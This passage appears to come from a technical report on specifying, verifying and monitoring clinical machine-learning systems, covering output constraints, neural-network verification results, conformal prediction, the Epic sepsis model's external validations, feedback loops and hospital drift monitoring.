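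But the limit is only a means of keeping glucose in a safe range, and it could leave glucose too high after a large meal. To prove that glucose stays in that range, engineers need a mathematical model of how the patient eats, exercises and absorbs insulin. Seshia and colleagues regard such modelling as a challenge of its own. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless, and a narrower one adds domain assumptions. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs.

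### Rules built into the output

Developers can also design a model's last step so that its output cannot break a given rule. In the diabetes experiment, predicted risks often fell as the time horizon lengthened because each horizon had its own model. Suppose that a single network instead considers eleven possibilities: the patient develops diabetes in year 1, in year 2 and so on up to year 10, or not within ten years. A standard final step called softmax turns the network's raw outputs into eleven probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*₁₁, which are never negative and add up to 1. The risk by year *n* is then a running sum:

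*r*ₙ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If the probabilities for the first three years are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 percent, the cumulative risks are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 percent. Each year adds a number that cannot be negative, so the cumulative risk cannot fall, whatever the patient's data or the trained weights.

Logical rules can work the same way. Every eye with severe retinopathy is also referable, so the last step can replace the score for "referable" with the larger of the scores for "referable" and "severe". If both scores use the same threshold, the model then never reports a severe case as not needing referral. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe methods that build in whole classes of rules, including linear inequalities and propositional logic (statements joined by "and", "or" and "not"). A driving model built this way cannot label a traffic light both red and green. They report that such rules can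 also improve performance. They also describe methods for rules that relate several cases to one another and need a richer logic, but these methods do not guarantee compliance.

A hard constraint on treatment decisions reduces the number of forbidden recommendations to zero, which a penalty in training could not do for the AI Clinician. Software deletes the forbidden doses from the list, and the model picks the best of those that remain, so it needs no retraining. For a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 55, the software would delete the option of giving no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour. Engineers have to check that at least one dose always remains, as it does under the four scenarios in the AI Clinician study.

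These steps work for a model of any size because they act only on its outputs. They assume that the rule is right and that any measurement it depends on is correct. If the blood pressure sensor reads 70 when the true value is 50, the software deletes nothing. A prediction that obeys the rule can also be wrong. If the retinal model wrongly gives a healthy eye a high score for "severe", the last step wrongly marks the eye as referable too.

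### Proofs about a finished network

Some requirements concern how a network responds to a whole range of inputs, and a simple last step cannot secure them. Formal verification starts from the trained network and tries to prove a property for every input in a stated region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as

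∀*x* ∈ *X*, *ψ*(*f*(*x*))

which means that for every input *x* in the region *X*, the output of the network *f* has the property *ψ*. The tool looks for a counterexample, and the property is proved if the tool can show that none exists.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. For a layer with weights *W* and constants *b*, the largest possible output is

*u*ₒᵤₜ = *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*

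where *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the input ranges, and *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ contain the positive and negative weights. In other words, the calculation uses the top of an input's range where its weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative.

A toy network recommends an insulin dose from a glucose score *a* and a meal score *b*. It has two hidden values, max(0, 2*a* + *b*) and max(0, *a* + *b*), and the dose is the first minus the second. The requirement is that the dose never exceeds 3 units when *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1. The first hidden value is at most 5 and the second is at least 1, so the dose is at most 4. This bound is too loose to show whether the requirement is met. A verification tool can then split the region into four and repeat the calculation for each part.

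| Part of the region | Largest first value | Smallest second value | Upper bound on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* from 1 to 1.5, *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| *a* from 1 to 1.5, *b* from 0.5 to 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| *a* from 1.5 to 2, *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| *a* from 1.5 to 2, *b* from 0.5 to 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

No bound exceeds 3, so the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. The first attempt failed because it treated the two hidden values as independent, although both depend on the same *a* and *b*. Better tools track this dependence. Here both hidden values are always positive, so the dose equals *a*, which is at most 2.

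The number of parts can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The general problem for networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A "complete" tool keeps splitting the problem until it finds an answer or runs out of time. An "incomplete" tool calculates bounds once and may return "unknown".

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the progress of verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

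| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Acceptable advice within given ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | Same classification throughout a region around a sentence and its rephrasings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
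| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after limited changes to between one and all 150,528 pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is not the only obstacle. The tool settled every case for VGG16 but only 61.5 percent for transformers almost two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. But the comparison is uneven, because the designers of the transformer test had left out the easy cases. A competing tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the organisers rejected ten of its results on other tests. False proofs are hard to detect on the transformer test, because its designers had also removed the cases for which they found a counterexample.

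Memory also limits the tools. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks by dividing the stored weights between two processors, without changing the bounds. Developers can also design a network so that its output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as its input changes, which means each answer takes much less computation to certify. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work that extends this approach to models with a billion parameters.

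The chatbot filters are the closest of these examples to medicine. One recognises medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice, and the other recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The tool refuted 61 percent of the properties. In each of these cases, the filter misclassified at least one point in the region around the sentence. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the region also contains points that no real sentence produces. A proof also doesn't cover rephrasings outside the region.

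A proof that small changes to an image won't change its label also doesn't show that the label is right. One network in the competition correctly labelled 83.5 percent of small photographs of everyday objects, and a tool could prove that the label stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel for 66.0 percent. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, 57.2 percent of labels were correct and 35.5 percent could be proved to stay correct. A clinic could hardly use a model with such results, and neither limit describes the changes caused by a blurred lens or a new camera. Verification is better suited to an artificial pancreas, where engineers can describe the dangerous states using a few physical quantities.

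### Sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee for models of any size. It returns a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 90 percent. It needs only the model's outputs and some labelled cases, called calibration cases, that the developers did not use for training.

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each of the five grades of retinopathy, and the clinic has 99 calibration photographs, each from a different patient. The procedure has three steps.

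1. For each calibration photograph, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true grade.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of photographs and *α* is the accepted error rate. With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Call it *q*.
3. For a new photograph, include every grade whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

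If *q* is 0.85, the set includes every grade with a probability of at least 15 percent. For a patient with probabilities of 5 percent for no disease, 20 for mild, 60 for moderate, 12 for severe and 3 for the most advanced grade, the set is "mild or moderate".

The proof assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true grade. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated. However, a poor model produces larger sets, and a set of all five grades is useless even though it is always right. The specification should therefore also limit the size of the sets: "For at least 80 percent of patients, the set lies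 entirely on one side of the referral threshold."

The main assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases, so that their order carries no information. A new camera would violate this assumption. The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 photographs, the actual rate at one clinic has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 86 or 94 percent. With 999 photographs, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

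The overall rate can also look good when the rate for one group is poor. If 90 percent of patients belong to group A and 10 percent to group B, the sets could contain the true grade for 94 percent of group A and only 54 percent of group B, and the overall rate would still be 90 percent. The clinic can calibrate each group separately, which guarantees the rate for each one but requires enough labelled cases from both. It can also calibrate each grade separately, so that errors are not concentrated among the severe cases. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual patient and still give useful sets.

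The method works for a language model that chooses from a fixed list, such as five grades or ten diagnoses. Free text is harder, because nobody can list all the possible answers or easily define which count as correct.

### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A tool that reports a proof can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier programs could certify answers as robust when they were not, and that an attacker could exploit this. It presents a replacement written in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about programs written in it.

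Rounding is another source of error. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds as it runs the network, so a proof with no margin may not hold on the hospital's machine. For the toy insulin network, the calculated upper bound was exactly 3 units in two parts of the region. If 3 units is the real limit, engineers should ask for a proof that the output stays at or below 2.9. Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

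Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, took 89 published algorithms that make language models faster or smaller and had a language model rewrite them as formal proofs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted a proof only if no step was missing. The proofs established that eight published methods for speeding up text generation are exact, meaning that they do not change what the model would produce. Five of the eight had previously been claimed to be exact without a proof.

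Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement of the problem. Sadalski and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses what the field means by it. They also don't try to prove some properties, such as the quality of a language model's answers, which they measure with benchmarks because it depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

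A clinical rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team requires that the sepsis risk *f* never falls when the temperature *t* rises and the patient's other data *x* stay the same:

for all *x* and all *t* ≤ *t*′, *f*(*x*, *t*) ≤ *f*(*x*, *t*′)

Developers could build a sepsis model whose predicted risk never falls as temperature rises, and the proof assistant Lean could check every step of a proof that the model obeys this rule. The rule would still be dangerous, because an abnormally low temperature can also be a sign of sepsis. A model that obeys it can never give a patient at 35°C a higher risk than the same patient at 37°C.

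A nurse would probably object to that last sentence immediately but might miss the same problem in the formula. The team should therefore show reviewers concrete consequences of a formal statement, such as pairs of patients whose order it fixes, before anyone starts a proof. The team can also check the rule against past records. If patients at 35 degrees developed sepsis more often than otherwise similar patients at 37, the rule needs to change, even if the model satisfies it.

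## Does a specification met at release still hold in use?

A test or proof can show that a component meets its specification, S, but the requirement, R, holds only while the domain assumptions, D, are also true. After release, a hospital can keep few of these assumptions true. Its mix of patients changes, doctors treat the people the model flags, and nurses may stop answering alerts that are usually wrong.

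### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. The software computed a score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

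Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 percent. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent.

The two sides had defined sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which do not show when a patient became ill in a clinically meaningful sense. A hospital that had put its own definition into the purchase contract could have found the disagreement before switching the alert on.

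The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a study in which the model's success at identifying high-risk patients was 87 percent overall. It fell to 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably areas under the curve, because the sensitivity in Michigan was much lower.

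Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), using 227,091 encounters from four health systems that had each retrained it. It outperformed the first version at every site, but the results differed widely between sites.

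| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which sensitivity is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The last row is due to Epic's advice not to rely on a score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60 to 42 percent. Staff may have recognised sepsis in some of them without the score.

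The choice of definition still matters with the new version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one set of scores from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham against three established definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. For the definition used in training, it dropped from 0.89 across all encounters to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients are easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

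Whether testers score whole hospital stays or individual predictions matters even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system, using the version of the model without local retraining. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave an area under the curve of 0.86, with six false alerts per correct one. Judging the predictions hour by hour gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts per correct one. Local retraining probably helps, since Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours.

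Tuttle and colleagues also simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that mattered. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts to reduce the burden on staff. A hospital that follows this advice should test the alert with the silencing rule switched on.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first version four years after the Michigan study.

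Performance can also change within one hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of recording data among the causes. Studies differ on how large the change is. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) describes a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in five and a half months, and *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality model* (2026) reports only a modest decline from the original results. Hospitals therefore have to measure drift, since they can't assume that models stay accurate for a standard length of time.

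### Predictions that change the outcome

Hospitals use a sepsis alert to change what happens to patients, and this kind of influence can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to reduce the use of palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the people who would benefit most.

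Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the first group still survive six months, but only 30 of the second do.

The opposite can happen with a useful model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Before doctors see the warnings, 40 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 develop low blood pressure. Once doctors act on the warnings, they prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

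| | Radiotherapy, before | Radiotherapy, after | Blood pressure, before | Blood pressure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the bad outcome | 80 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 85 of 1,000 | 55 of 1,000 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

If both hospitals monitored only the area under the curve, the cancer centre would keep a model that causes 20 deaths, and the other hospital might abandon one that protects 30 patients.

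Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the area under the curve cannot fall in a case like the radiotherapy example if the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group. They also list when a rise means harm and when it means benefit. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model separates only two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Sepsis care doesn't fit the first assumption because doctors already treated some patients before the alert existed.

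A calibration check would detect a change in the cancer example, because the model predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 percent survive. But calibration would also worsen for the blood pressure warning, where the change is good. Under the same assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after release has changed either no treatments or only treatments that have no effect. A calibration requirement for the sepsis alert should therefore apply to patients whose care the alert has not influenced.

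Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the measurements instead. For positive predictive value (PPV), their formula amounts to

corrected PPV = observed PPV + (share of all patients in whom the model prevented the outcome) / (share of all patients flagged)

For the blood pressure warning, this gives 0.10 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.40, the value before doctors saw the warnings. The correction can be large. In their simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40 percent below its true value and the observed PPV about 65 percent below.

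The 3 percent can't be measured directly, because nobody observes a prevented case. Analysts estimate it from the effect of the treatment, and the estimate is biased if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't show. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas the sepsis alert makes 96 a day.

Errors in sepsis labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition used by Wong and colleagues counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis. They acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. The effect was probably small, since the sepsis rate did not change noticeably and staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version.

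### The same alert in different hands

The specification for the sepsis alert ends when the software pages a nurse, but the benefit depends on what the nurse does next. Suppose nurses without the alert would notice 60 of 100 patients with sepsis in time. The alert flags 80 of the 100, including 30 of the 40 the nurses would have missed.

| What the nurses do | Patients noticed in time |
|---|---|
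| Check every flagged patient and watch the others as carefully as before | 90 |
| Check every flagged patient but assume that the others are well | 80 |
| Watch everyone as before but respond to only 13% of alerts | 64 |
| Respond to half of the alerts and assume that the other patients are well | 40 |

The alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent in every row. In the last row, patients are worse off than with no alert, and increasing the sensitivity to 90 percent would raise the number noticed only from 40 to 45.

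Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it, and they may already have known about some of the patients. The Michigan data suggest that such prior knowledge is common. Of the 843 sepsis cases that the first version flagged, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient whom the alert could have helped to get antibiotics sooner.

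Over-reliance is the opposite problem. Physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues followed some of the bad advice they received. A hospital can't calculate the accuracy of doctor and model together from their separate accuracies, because the result depends on whether they make the same mistakes and on which answer is used when they disagree.

The most encouraging evidence comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. However, the study did not randomise response times, so the difference may have other causes. For instance, clinicians may have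 responded faster on quieter wards, where patients also received better care in other ways.

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which randomly chosen wards or clinicians get the model and the others do not. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They are easier to justify for a product that hundreds of hospitals use than for one hospital's own model. A joint requirement could read: "Wards with the alert start antibiotics at least 30 minutes earlier, on average, than wards without it. For patients whom the alert misses, recognition comes no later than on the other wards." The second sentence guards against nurses assuming that a patient is well because the alert is silent. A supplier alone could not guarantee either result, so the hospital has to share responsibility for it.

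### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate check on inputs or outputs during use. Lewis and colleagues place it in the ML-enabled system, outside the ML component, and have it raise an alert or trigger an action when a measurement reaches a preset threshold.

The simplest monitors check whether one patient's data lie within the operating conditions. Ordinary code can reject a temperature of 365 degrees or detect a missing blood count. A patient's values can also look normal individually but form a combination that was not in the training data. To catch this, developers can add a second model that estimates how unusual the whole set of inputs is.

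These checks can also be wrong. One of them, Epic's rule about blood counts in the first hour, left between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases without a usable score. In the SMIRK braking system, the model that rejected unfamiliar images greatly reduced false detections but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. The specification should therefore limit both the share of unsuitable inputs that a check accepts and the share of suitable inputs that it rejects. Engineers then need to test the component and the check together.

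Hospitals can run some of these tests before they accept the product. In *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, Mahadevaiah and colleagues (2020) suggest trying incomplete data, incorrect data and a power failure to check that the system gives a suitable error message and, if necessary, shuts down in an orderly way. They also recommend testing again after the supplier has connected the product to the hospital's records, since the two systems may define a clinical term differently.

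When a monitor rejects an input, a person has to decide instead. Nurses may take the absence of an alert to mean low risk, so the screen must clearly state that there is no score. A nurse can then screen the patient by hand. This fallback depends on the domain assumptions that a nurse is free and can still recognise sepsis without the software. Mahadevaiah and colleagues warned that clinicians might lose the ability to decide for themselves, which would matter most when the computer is down or a patient has a rare condition. The hospital could set this requirement: "Every six months, nurses assess simulated patients without the alert. They recognise at least as many sepsis cases as they did before the alert was released."

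### Limits on drift

Other monitors track changes across many patients. They can detect changes in inputs or in the number of alerts within days, because measuring these requires no labels. But a hospital that tests 20 inputs every week, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, will get at least one false alarm in about 64 percent of weeks if the tests are independent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per test, the hospital can expect about one false alarm a year, but it will take longer to notice small changes.

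Input monitoring would have detected nothing at the cancer centre, because the patients and their tumours stayed the same while the treatment changed. To know whether the model still works, the hospital needs data on what happened to the patients.

Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and an alert with a sensitivity of 80 percent at release. The hospital requires the alert to flag at least 148 of the last 200 cases. If sensitivity is still 80 percent, the alert will fail this check less than 2 percent of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 70 percent, it will fail about 88 percent of the time. But collecting 200 cases takes four months, and at 70 percent sensitivity the alert will miss about 20 more patients in that time than it would have at 80 percent. Reviewers also need time to read the charts, including those of patients the alert did not flag, to find the cases it missed.

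*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes testing after each new outcome instead of waiting for a complete batch. This could reveal a large decline sooner, but the hospital would still have to wait for the outcomes.

Hospitals can get labels that the alert has not altered, but each method has a drawback. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the model ran without showing clinicians its scores, so they could not react to them. This works well before release, but Wong and colleagues could not test both versions this way because their hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital could also withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients after release, but Ansari and colleagues point out that those patients may then receive worse care. Monitoring patient outcomes avoids this problem, but an improvement might come from a new treatment or a mild winter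 rather than the alert.

The specification should combine several measurements, because no single one is enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends monitoring the system's accuracy, how often staff override it, and how quickly they respond. The requirements below are invented.

| What the hospital monitors | Requirement for the sepsis alert | Action if it fails |
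|---|---|---|
| One patient's inputs | A recent blood count is available and all vital signs are within stated ranges | The screen shows "no score" and a nurse screens the patient |
| Number of alerts | The weekly rate stays within 25 percent of the rate at release | Data staff look for a cause within two working days |
| Response | Nurses check at least 80 percent of flagged patients within 30 minutes | The ward reviews its staffing and the alert threshold |
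| Sensitivity | The alert flags at least 148 of the last 200 sepsis cases | The hospital restricts the alert or switches it off |
| Treatment | The median time to antibiotics is no longer than before release | Clinicians review the delayed cases |

### When to retrain and when to withdraw

Retraining a model in response to drift can make a feedback loop worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0 percent for similar patients, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

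Retraining the blood pressure warning could cause the opposite error. In the new records, only 10 percent of the flagged patients would have developed low blood pressure, although 40 percent would have done so without treatment. The new version might therefore stop flagging such patients, and doctors might stop giving them the treatment that prevents it.

A held-out test on the same records would not reveal either problem, because the test labels would have the same bias as the training labels. A change control plan that relied on that test alone could therefore let through a worse version, even with the regulator's approval of the plan. The plan needs rules such as: "The supplier does not retrain on outcomes that the alert may have influenced unless the retraining accounts for the treatment those patients received. Clinicians review every group of patients whom the new version would no longer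 flag."

Sometimes the hospital should recalibrate the scores, limit the alert to certain wards or withdraw it. Accuracy alone doesn't measure whether patients are better off, so the hospital should consider their treatment and outcomes before it withdraws a model that seems to be declining. But if there are signs of serious harm, it shouldn't have to wait for proof. The contract should let a named clinician switch the alert off immediately, without the supplier's consent, and the ward needs enough staff to return to manual screening.

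### How many hospitals monitor their models?

The US government's health technology office reports that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Of those hospitals, 82 percent evaluated models for accuracy, 74 percent evaluated them for bias and 79 percent monitored them after implementation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025).

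*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) gives lower figures for 2024: 70.7 percent for accuracy, 56.9 percent for bias and 58.1 percent for monitoring after implementation. They are probably lower because they count only hospitals that made these checks on most or all of their models. ASTP also found that fewer hospitals covered most or all of their models than covered some. The figures for accuracy and bias rose from 62.6 and 45 percent in 2023.

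These answers are self-reported and don't show how good the monitoring was. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) says the national survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models had undergone each kind of evaluation. A hospital that calculated the area under the curve once a year could presumably count that as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous drift detection.

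Responsibility is also often divided. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This can bring in more expertise, but it may leave nobody clearly responsible for acting on a bad result. The hospital should therefore name one person for each limit in the specification who receives the result and has the authority to restrict the model.
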